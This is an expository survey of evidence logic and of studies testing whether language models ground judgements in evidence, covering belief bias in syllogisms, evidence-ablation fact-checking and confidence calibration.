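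True evidence can make someone lose a true belief, as Baltag and colleagues show with a model of five situations. The same can happen to the investigator if the break-in was in the first hour. The investigator correctly believes that it happened before 1 a.m., and even knows it, because the union of the neighbour's and porter's reports is a justification that includes situation 1. Then someone truthfully reports that it happened in either the first hour or the last, {1,4}. Combined with the driver's mistaken report, this supports situation 4. There is now an argument for each of the four hours, so the investigator no longer believes anything about the time. Baltag and colleagues call such evidence misleading because it is true but produces a false conclusion when combined with the evidence the person already had.

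Removing the evidence for P deletes every piece that lies inside P:

new collection = old collection − {X : X ⊆ P}

If we remove the evidence for "after midnight" from the original model, we lose the driver's report. The neighbour's and porter's reports then leave only situation 2, so the investigator has a more precise belief than before. If we instead remove the evidence for {2,3}, we lose the porter's report. The neighbour and the driver then contradict each other, and the investigator has no belief about the time.

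Van Benthem and Pacuit point out that a belief can also survive the removal of the evidence for it. In Ana's case, neither of the two pieces of evidence entails "Ana's ticket was refunded" on its own, so removing the evidence for that claim deletes nothing. To end the belief, we have to delete one of the two pieces. Experimenters who remove evidence from a prompt can run into the same problem, because deleting only the sentences that state a claim may leave all its support in place.

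A public announcement is a stronger operation that treats new information as infallible. If the investigator learns for certain that the break-in happened before midnight, situations 3 and 4 disappear from the model, along with the driver's report. The investigator then believes the break-in happened in the hour before midnight.

The same definitions apply to groups that pool their evidence. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, discuss the surprising result that a group can know less than one of its members. Suppose the break-in happened before midnight, one detective has heard only the neighbour, and another has heard only the driver. The first detective knows it happened before midnight, but once they share their evidence, neither believes anything about the time. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes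 defend this result by arguing that people cannot tell which of their beliefs are knowledge, so the best they can do is share all their evidence, including the misleading parts.

### Compared with justification logic

Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit describe their approach as coarser than justification logic, because it has no terms for reasons. An evidence model contains both pieces of evidence about Ana's ticket and lets us calculate that their overlap supports the refund, but it has no term like x·y to record that anyone drew the inference. It therefore cannot represent Alfred, who had good evidence for a claim but believed it for another reason.

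Like standard epistemic logic, evidence models cannot distinguish claims that are true in exactly the same situations, so every agent in them believes necessary truths such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022), in *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, accept that their models describe only highly idealised reasoners. Sedlár (2026), in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, applies the idea of a justification that nothing contradicts to logics that drop some of these idealisations.

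Another difficulty is that an evidence model can separate supported claims from merely plausible ones only if whoever builds it leaves out assumptions that are merely plausible. Every belief in the model comes from the evidence, so as it stands the model cannot represent Ben, who had a strong hunch about the concert but no reason for it. We could include him by entering the hunch as evidence, and the 2022 paper explicitly allows evidence to include prior defaults and biases. But "the concert was cancelled" would then have evidence for it, and since nothing in the two ticket statements contradicts it, Ben's belief would count as justified.

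In return, sets can represent conflict. Two pieces of evidence that contradict each other have no situation in common, and an empty overlap doesn't count as evidence. The investigator can hear the neighbour and the driver contradict each other and still have consistent beliefs. New evidence can also remove beliefs, which the axioms of justification logic do not allow. The basic models have no degrees of support, but *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) connects them to Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns numerical weights to pieces of evidence.

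### Asking a language model for both sides

A true-or-false question does not let a language model report that it has evidence on both sides, or on neither. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate prompts to ask the model whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. Their software repeats each question three times and takes the majority answer. The idea of allowing for both and neither goes back to the logician Nuel Belnap, who in the 1970s described how a computer could reason with incomplete or contradictory information.

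Each answer can be yes, no or undefined, which allows nine pairs. Only four appeared, because undefined was reserved for malformed or missing replies and there were none. The researchers tested the method on 400 answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives results for the three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

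| The model can verify the answer | The model can refute it | Share on GPQA | Share on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 21% | 23% |
| no | yes | 38% | 36% |
| yes | yes | 30% | 31% |
| no | no | 11% | 11% |

Allen and colleagues treat the first two rows as verdicts of "true" and "false" and the other two as abstentions. They compared these verdicts with the models' answers to a single true-or-false question. They scored both with macro F1, which averages a model's performance on the correct and the incorrect answers and equals 1 if it makes no mistakes. For the larger models, the two-question method scored 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 for the single question. It also took nearly three times as long and used about twice as many tokens.

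The comparison favours the two-question method because its score covers only the answers on which it gave a verdict, 59 per cent on GPQA and 58 per cent on SimpleQA. The single-question method was scored on nearly all answers. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement comes from abstaining on difficult cases, but other ways of abstaining might work equally well. A fairer test would let the single-question method skip the same share of answers, for instance those on which the model was least confident.

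The shares of "both" and "neither" also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. With short prompts, GPT-4o both verified and refuted 6 per cent of the SimpleQA answers. With prompts that asked it to reason step by step, it did so for 56 per cent. Allen and colleagues conclude that models contradict themselves more often than they lack information, but with the short prompts, five of the six models tested on SimpleQA produced "neither" more often than "both". The longer refutation prompt tells the model to build a case against the answer, and the longer verification prompt tells it not to look for faults. A model that follows both instructions may well argue for each side in turn. Many of the "both" results may therefore come from the prompts rather than from contradictions in the model's parametric knowledge, which is how Allen and colleagues explain them. They ran the tests in May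 2025 on models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact shares.

The pairs of answers then go into a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Allen and colleagues prove that its rules remain sound and complete when a language model supplies the basic facts. This guarantees that the inferences are valid, but not that the model's verdicts are correct. In a demonstration, they wrote 228 statements about medicines, including some rules they knew to be false, such as one that implied benzodiazepines are not addictive. The software derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's checks of these exposed 92 conflicts, including conclusions that each of 25 opioids was not addictive. The program could keep reasoning despite the conflicts. Since the researchers planted the errors, the demonstration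 shows that the method can catch well-known medical mistakes, but not how many subtler ones it would miss.

The four results also do not correspond neatly to four states of the evidence. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, even though there is evidence on both sides. Allen and colleagues explain that low doses protect the heart in some groups of patients but carry a risk of bleeding in others. In another example, the difficulty was what the claim meant. A model gave the same "neither" result for the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because it is correct only from a European point of view.

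An evidence model includes the witnesses' reports regardless of what the investigator concludes, whereas Allen and colleagues' method records only the conclusions. A language model's reply of "verified" may be based on something like a report, or only on the claim's plausibility. The researchers suggest adding documents retrieved from an outside collection to both prompts, so that readers could compare each verdict with the evidence for it.

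## Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

Syllogisms cleanly separate the support for a claim from its believability. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion is true in every situation where both premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so an experimenter can make the conclusion more or less believable without changing the support for it. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

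| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone who judges only the form must give them the same verdict. The conclusion that roses are flowers is true, believable and consistent with the premises, but it doesn't follow from them, since mice also need water and aren't flowers.

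In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people often accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and reject a valid one if they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias. Researchers who study language models usually use the broader term "content effects", which covers any influence of a problem's subject matter on judgements about its form.

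### Errors in each combination

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premise forms and ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half the conclusions were true in the real world ("some dogs are canines") and half were false ("some dogs are cats"). They prompted each model to answer "valid" if the conclusion logically followed from the premises, and "invalid" otherwise.

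The table shows how often the models were wrong when they had to answer immediately. Newer models do much better.

| Argument | Conclusion | Average of the ten models | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | believable | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| valid | unbelievable | 36% | 39% | 10% |
| invalid | believable | 20% | 33% | 14% |
| invalid | unbelievable | 7% | 2% | 8% |

On average, the models accepted a fifth of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They were even more likely to make the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion was unbelievable.

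Bertolazzi and colleagues combine these results into a single number. If A is accuracy, V and I stand for valid and invalid, and B and U for believable and unbelievable, then:

content effect = ½ × [(A_VB − A_VU) + (A_IU − A_IB)]

The result is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the verdict. It was 0.35 for Qwen2.5-32B and ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 across the ten models. The range fell to between −0.01 and 0.15 when the models were prompted to reason step by step before answering.

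### Validity and plausibility in the activations

A language model computes its activations in a series of layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded them at the last position before the model's answer. For each layer, they averaged them over the arguments that the model called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid:

validity direction = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

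They found a plausibility direction the same way, using a separate task in which the model judged single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", true or false. They based both directions on the model's own verdicts rather than the correct answers because they wanted to find what the model treats as valid or true.

The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the two models they examined most closely, the validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, they found directions for whether one term is broader than another and whether a request is harmless. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

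Changing the activations also changed the verdicts. The researchers subtracted the plausibility direction when a model was about to call an argument valid and added it when the model was about to call the argument invalid. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts. The validity direction had a similar effect on judgements about whether statements were true.

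This is good evidence that the two judgements share something inside the model, but the shared part could be a general tendency to approve rather than a confused concept of validity, since "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. Consistent with this, the interventions worked in the later layers, which are closer to the answer. The comparison tasks don't rule it out, because saying that one term is broader than another doesn't express approval.

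Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was larger where the validity and plausibility directions were more similar, rising by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias without significantly changing the similarity, so a model can have closely aligned directions and still distinguish validity from plausibility in its answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the position just before the answer, so they could not tell how the written reasoning reduced the bias.

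They also tried to remove the bias by subtracting a model's average activations on the plausibility task from its average on the validity task, then adding 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The remaining mistakes had little to do with believability. Removing a bias towards plausible conclusions is therefore not enough to make a model recognise which conclusions have support.

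Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the bias comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions.

### Impossible and merely unlikely sentences

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured plausibility by asking models whether statements were true. Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences, but Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that this can be badly misleading. They tested models that had completed only the first stage of training, using sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", which describes something unlikely but possible. Replacing "guest" with "medication" makes the event impossible, since medication can't discover anything.

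The table shows how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, across 154 pairs of English sentences. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more probable (lowest and highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

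The sentences in a pair differ only in their last word, so the comparison depends almost entirely on two probabilities:

P(guest | The cure … by the)  and  P(medication | The cure … by the)

The word "medication" has an advantage because it often appears in texts about cures and diseases. Word frequency also affected the results. In Mandarin, no model did better than chance on the equivalent of the last row. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised performance on this row above chance.

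A sentence's probability therefore reflects its topic and vocabulary as well as its plausibility. The models were not asked whether medication can discover cures, so the study doesn't show that they would say it can. It also covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can do. Still, its result is a good reason not to use sentence probability to test whether a model recognises when a claim is supported. The conclusion of a syllogism repeats words from its premises, which could make it more probable whether or not it follows.

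### Is it a mistake to use what one believes?

Outside a logic exercise, taking believability into account is often reasonable. If a valid argument concludes that whales walk, anyone who knows they don't should reject the conclusion and infer that one of the premises is false. When an argument is too long to check with certainty, an absurd conclusion is a good reason to suspect a mistake. A model that is less likely to accept arguments for unbelievable conclusions may often help its users.

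However, the prompts in these experiments asked only whether the conclusion follows. A model can reject "whales walk" and still recognise that it follows from the premises. In practice, a user might ask whether the two ticket statements show that the concert was cancelled, and the model might say yes because cancellations are a common reason for refunds. The user probably knows this already and may now count it twice, once as background knowledge and once as evidence.

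This reply assumes that the model and the experimenter mean the same thing by "follows". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) studied inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement differ. Most people would infer "You may have cake" from "You may have cake or fruit", but standard formal logic does not allow it. Standard logic does allow the inference from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which most people would reject.

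The researchers compared four reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with three ordinary chat models. When the prompt didn't specify a standard, the reasoning models followed formal logic on 67 to 84 per cent of these inferences, and the ordinary models on 21 to 35 per cent. The reasoning models followed formal logic on 93 to 99 per cent when the prompt asked for it strictly, and on 24 to 48 per cent when the prompt asked for everyday intuition. The labels for everyday judgement came from the literature on logic and language, not from a survey, but the instructions had a clear effect, so experimenters who want to test strict logical inference should ask for it in the prompt.

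### Newer models

The best models now show almost no belief bias on simple syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 arguments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each judged at least 99 per cent correctly. These four models were less than two percentage points more accurate when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted.

The gap was as large as 47 points for weaker models, but this figure is hard to interpret. Many of the arguments used invented words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most arguments in the "conflict" group were valid and most in the "agreement" group were invalid. A model that rejected every argument would therefore have a gap of about 52 points even if it had no belief bias. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted only 16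 per cent of the valid arguments, so a general reluctance to accept arguments probably explains much of its gap. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it gives a model that rejects everything a content effect of zero.

Some apparent errors also depend on which logic the experimenter uses. Traditional logic takes "All unicorns are hairy animals" to imply that unicorns exist, but modern logic does not. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional logic therefore accepts 24 forms of syllogism and modern logic only 15. GPT-5 followed modern logic in all their tests, in both English and Chinese, so a test that used the traditional rules would count its answers on the other nine forms as errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the traditional rules, which may have raised their error rates for valid arguments. But they tested the same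 forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions, so the choice of rules is unlikely to explain the difference in error rates between the two.

Ozeki and colleagues also included inferences such as "It is raining. Therefore, it is raining and it is cold." The added claim is believable and consistent with the rain, but nothing supports it. The reasoning models rejected all of these inferences. The ordinary models rejected 88 per cent when they reasoned step by step and 57 per cent when they answered immediately. They did not necessarily accept the other 43 per cent, because one of them often answered "undetermined".

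A model can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 had to decide whether the statements in each of 256 syllogisms could all be true together, and draw a diagram if they could. It was right about 255, but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of those. A model reasoning step by step can also end up defending a conclusion it already finds believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that argued for "No birds are cows" from premises irrelevant to whether birds could be cows.

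One way to prevent this is to remove the content before judging the argument. In a competition at SemEval-2026, a workshop on evaluating language systems, entrants had to judge syllogisms without being swayed by believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The penalty for the content effect is severe because the effect, like accuracy, is measured in percentage points. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real-world terms. It reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, but its content effect of 2.15 points reduced its score to 44.9. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score of 100 with a system that translates each argument into its logical form and looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Believability can't affect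 the lookup, but because the success comes from the table, it doesn't show that a language model would judge the arguments equally well by itself.

Syllogisms also give a model all its premises at once, whereas *DERELAB* (2026) tested models that had to revise a conclusion after receiving new information. It found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one of the models, Qwen3-32B.

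## Fact-checking after the evidence is removed

A language model can correctly confirm that "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" without using the document in its prompt, because its training data probably mentioned Queen many times. Experimenters can avoid this problem with syllogisms by writing valid arguments with false conclusions. In ordinary fact-checking, however, most claims that a reliable document supports are also true, so a model can score well by relying on what it already knows, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it used the evidence.

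A better test is to delete the sentence that a verdict depends on. The verdict should then change, or the model's confidence should at least fall, unless the document contains other support.

The right response to a deletion also depends on the question. A model asked whether the claim is true can use everything it has learned, so it should still say yes about Queen without the document. If it is asked whether the evidence supports the claim, it should consider only the document, and its answer should change once the supporting sentence is missing.

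### Deleting what the model cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, turned the idea into a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

1. The model reads a claim and a numbered set of sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and lists the sentences that justify its answer.
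2. The researchers delete the sentences it listed.
3. The model judges the claim again using the sentences that are left, and the researchers delete whatever it cites this time. They continue for four rounds after the first verdict.

The third answer is for documents that don't establish whether the claim is true or false. A fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes the rule that a claim's absence from the documents never counts as refutation, because a model without this rule tends to confuse the two.

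In the Queen example, sentence 1 supports the claim. The model should answer "support" in round 0 and cite sentence 1, which the researchers then delete. If nothing else in the document supports the claim, the model should answer "not enough information" in every later round. Deng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could instead keep answering "support" while citing an unrelated sentence, such as sentence 7, a sentence that didn't exist, or nothing at all. If it cites sentence 7, the researchers delete that too before the next round. In the other two cases there is nothing to delete, so the next round repeats the same question about the same text.

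The researchers used four collections of claims. FEVER has 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia, and SciFact has 1,409 scientific claims to check against research abstracts. Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID cover climate change and COVID-19. The researchers kept only claims whose original label was "support" or "refute". If aᵣ is the share of claims that still get their original label in round r, the three metrics are:

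- immediate sensitivity (IS) = 1 − a₁/a₀
- end-state retention (ER) = 1 − a₄/a₀
- ideal offset (IO) = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

All three metrics are high when removing the evidence also removes the verdict, even though the second metric's name suggests otherwise. The table gives the metrics for FEVER as percentages. The accuracies for rounds 1 and 4 can be calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 4 | IS | ER | IO |
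|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% | 55 | 78 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% | 75 | 98 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% | 67 | 95 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% | 44 | 68 | 63 |

Qwen and Llama were equally accurate before any evidence was deleted, but after four deletions Llama still gave the original verdict on 27 per cent of the claims and Qwen on 4 per cent. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference.

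The round 1 figures probably overstate the models' reliance on stored knowledge. In round 0, the models cited only 65 to 70 per cent of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, so some support often remained after the first deletion. The annotators had also missed some evidence. A model that finds another supporting sentence in round 1 is right to keep its verdict.

The later rounds are more informative, but they don't fully support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Gemini and Qwen eventually gave up nearly all their correct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini did too on the three collections other than FEVER, with an ER of at least 96. FEVER's claims may be easier to answer from memory because they are about subjects with Wikipedia articles.

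The researchers also compared a model's activations during the test with its activations when it had no document. On three of the four collections, they became more like the no-document activations as the researchers removed evidence. This is weak evidence that the model was relying on memory instead. Deleting sentences makes the prompt itself more like one without a document, which would probably shift the activations somewhat in that direction whatever the model relied on.

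*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes solvable puzzles unsolvable by deleting one example that the solution requires. Each unsolvable puzzle therefore has a solvable version that differs only by that example, and the method doesn't depend on the model's own citations.

### Training on missing evidence

Deng and colleagues also developed a training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), which turns each claim into two training examples. The first has the full document, and the target answer is the correct verdict with its evidence. The second has the same document without that evidence, and the target is "not enough information" with no citations. For Queen, the second example leaves out sentence 1. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

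loss = −log P(verdict, evidence | claim, full document) − log P(not enough information, no citations | claim, shortened document)

If the annotators had missed a supporting sentence, the shortened document would still support the claim, but the model would learn to say it didn't. The researchers therefore had three other models look for evidence independently, and added to the annotators' evidence any sentence that at least two chose.

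They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four collections. The fairest comparison is with a version that had the same training and added evidence but no shortened documents.

| Collection | Accuracy: original model | Trained without deletions | REAL | IS: original model | Trained without deletions | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 44 | 11 | 99 |
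| SciFact | 82.7% | 91.1% | 89.4% | 48 | 14 | 92 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 37 | 8 | 96 |
| Check-COVID | 83.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 45 | 13 | 93 |

Deng and colleagues report that REAL improves the use of evidence without sacrificing accuracy. This is true compared with the original model, but the model trained with REAL was less accurate than the version trained without deletions, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points on three collections and about 10 on Climate-FEVER. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, so the model may have abstained when the support was fragmentary. Part of that drop may not be a failure if the question is whether the evidence supports the claim. The version trained without deletions still gave its original verdict on 78 per cent of the Climate-FEVER claims after the evidence it cited was removed.

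That version's training examples never had "not enough information" as the right answer, so its low sensitivity may come from having learned not to give that answer rather than from memory. REAL's high scores should also be read with some caution, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. A model that abstained whenever a document lost any sentence would do equally well on these metrics. A useful control would be to delete an irrelevant sentence and check that the verdict stays the same.

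### Confidence with good, bad and irrelevant evidence

A model can become less sure of a verdict without changing it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured this by comparing models' confidence with four Bayesian principles: supporting evidence should make a hypothesis more probable, disconfirming evidence should make it less probable, irrelevant evidence should leave its probability unchanged, and stronger evidence should produce a higher probability than weaker evidence.

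The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions from SciQ, trivia questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was correct. The prompts contained either no evidence, the original supporting passage or an altered version of it. For "coincidental" evidence, the passage reached the right answer by a bad route, such as a guess or a vague memory. These are the results for SciQ:

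| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original passage | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half the passage | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Original plus some false sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False version of the passage | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
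| Passage for another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Coincidental | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

The original passage raised both models' confidence on all three sets of questions, consistent with the first principle. Irrelevant passages should have left confidence unchanged, but usually lowered it. Passages from a different subject lowered it less than those from the same subject. False passages had no consistent effect on confidence, and only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. On the mathematics problems, false working raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74 to 93 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent.

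Kim and colleagues also removed evidence gradually. With the full worked solutions in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 95 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly and was 99.8 per cent confident on average. After the researchers deleted 80 per cent of the sentences, its accuracy fell to 36 per cent, but its confidence fell only to 94 per cent. The researchers did not let the models explain their answers, and both models are now old, so newer models that can work through a problem may behave very differently.

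Stronger evidence generally raised the models' stated confidence, as the fourth principle requires, but did not reliably make them more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash, tested separately, was more confident with detailed evidence than with general evidence (97.6 per cent compared with 94.4 per cent) but less accurate (79.5 per cent compared with 87 per cent).

The Bayesian comparison has a serious flaw, because the principles apply to one fixed hypothesis but the models could change their answers. Suppose a model answers "oxygen" with 70 per cent confidence, then is given a false passage and answers "nitrogen" with 90 per cent confidence. Its recorded confidence has risen, even though its probability for "oxygen" has fallen, as the principle of disconfirmation requires. A proper test would record the probability of "oxygen" both times. The significance tests are also weak, since each overall comparison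 used only six pairs of averages, one for each combination of model and question set.

The prompt is also ambiguous. It asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", which mixes whether the guess is true with whether the evidence supports it. A model that has learned the answer but is given an irrelevant passage could reasonably report high confidence on the first question and low confidence on the second.

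### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, kept the two questions apart by rewarding a model separately for correct answers and for reasoning that agrees with the evidence. To score the reasoning, they used a classifier that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another:

support = P(entails) − P(contradicts)

For medical cases, the classifier compares the model's reasoning with one section of the patient's notes at a time, such as the imaging results, together with the main complaint and recent history. The support score is whichever result is furthest from zero, so one strong contradiction can outweigh several weak agreements. The researchers rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and combined it with the other rewards:

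reward = correct format + correctness + 2 × rescaled support

During training, the model writes eight answers to each case, and answers with above-average rewards become more likely. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 cardiac patients and 173 questions from past US bar examinations. The table shows the models with the most striking results in each field, before and after training.

| | Diagnosis, Llama 3.2 3B | Law, Llama 3.1 8B |
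|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 37.0 → 54.5 | 57.3 → 60.7 |
| Correct, with supported reasoning | 31.8% → 61.6% | 18.8% → 41.0% |
| Correct, but the evidence contradicts the reasoning | 6.2% → 3.4% | 12.8% → 4.3% |
| Wrong, and the evidence contradicts the reasoning | 11.6% → 2.4% | 10.3% → 6.0% |
| Share of correct answers with supported reasoning | 72.5% → 87.5% | 32.8% → 67.6% |

Correctness means accuracy in law and F1 score in diagnosis. The F1 score combines the share of the model's top three diagnoses that were right with the share of the patient's conditions they covered. The improvement in legal accuracy could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error was about nine points. In diagnosis, the Gemma models improved less than the Llama models.

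When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B only for format and correctness, without rewarding support, its diagnostic score was 57.5, three points higher than with the full reward. But its average support score was much lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.77.

A model can learn to score well with a particular classifier, so Tamo and colleagues checked the results with a different one. The share of diagnoses that were correct and had supported reasoning still rose for all five models, but by 1 to 16 points, compared with up to 30 under the original classifier. The improvement is therefore probably real but smaller than the main results suggest.

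The score also measures how well the notes support the model's reasoning, which can differ from how well they support its diagnosis. A model could copy accurate findings from the notes and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. One patient had a 90 per cent blockage in a major coronary artery and a raised level of troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle. The EvidenceRL model cited both in diagnosing a poor blood supply to the heart, and its reasoning scored 0.93. Another version, trained on examples of good answers, diagnosed a heart attack from the troponin and a stress test. Its reasoning scored −0.35, even though an acute heart attack was among the patient's recorded diagnoses. This is only one case, and the EvidenceRL model got all five of its diagnoses right, but it shows that an individual score can be unreliable.

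Tamo and colleagues found that the model's reasoning agreed with the notes more often after training. They did not delete the crucial findings and ask the model again, so their results do not show that its diagnoses depended on the notes. This is the same kind of agreement as that between Alfred's belief and his evidence.

### When the model already knows the answer

The main objection to Fact-Ablated Evaluation is that a model that learned in training where Queen formed is right to keep its answer. Deleting a sentence from a document doesn't make the claim less true, and the training data may have contained excellent evidence for it.

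Stored knowledge can help models check facts. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, asked models whether claims were true without giving them any evidence. They scored how well each model separated true claims from false ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without evidence. Three much smaller models averaged 72.0 without evidence and 77.5 with web search results, so evidence still helped them.

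A model can be right to keep its answer when the evidence is false. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, then showed them a passage. When a model had been right every time and the passage was false, DeepSeek-V3 kept its correct verdict 72 per cent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 40 per cent and Llama 3 8B 30 per cent. When a model had been wrong every time and the passage was accurate, the seven models corrected themselves only 25 to 44 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues scored the verdicts against the truth. If they had asked whether the passage supported the claim, keeping a correct verdict despite a false passage would have been a mistake.

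How readily a model accepts false evidence also depends on how convincing the evidence is. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models tended to ignore passages with swapped names and answer from memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent.

The objection therefore holds if the question is whether the claim is true. But in their prompt for judging with a document, Deng and colleagues told the model to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence". Knowing the answer doesn't justify saying that the remaining sentences support the claim, or citing an unrelated sentence. The objection does expose a weakness in the format, which allowed only one verdict, so a model couldn't report that a claim was true but unsupported by the document. Asking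 separately whether the claim is true and whether the document supports it would fix this.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, apply a more permissive standard, under which a model should abstain only if neither the documents nor its stored knowledge supports an answer. The studies therefore differ on what a model should do when it knows the answer but the documents don't support it:

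| Study | Question | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Does this evidence support the claim? | "Not enough information" |
| Kim and colleagues | A mixture of the two | Unclear |
| Tamo and colleagues | Both, with separate rewards | The correct answer, for only part of the reward |
| Sun and colleagues | Is the claim true? | The correct verdict |
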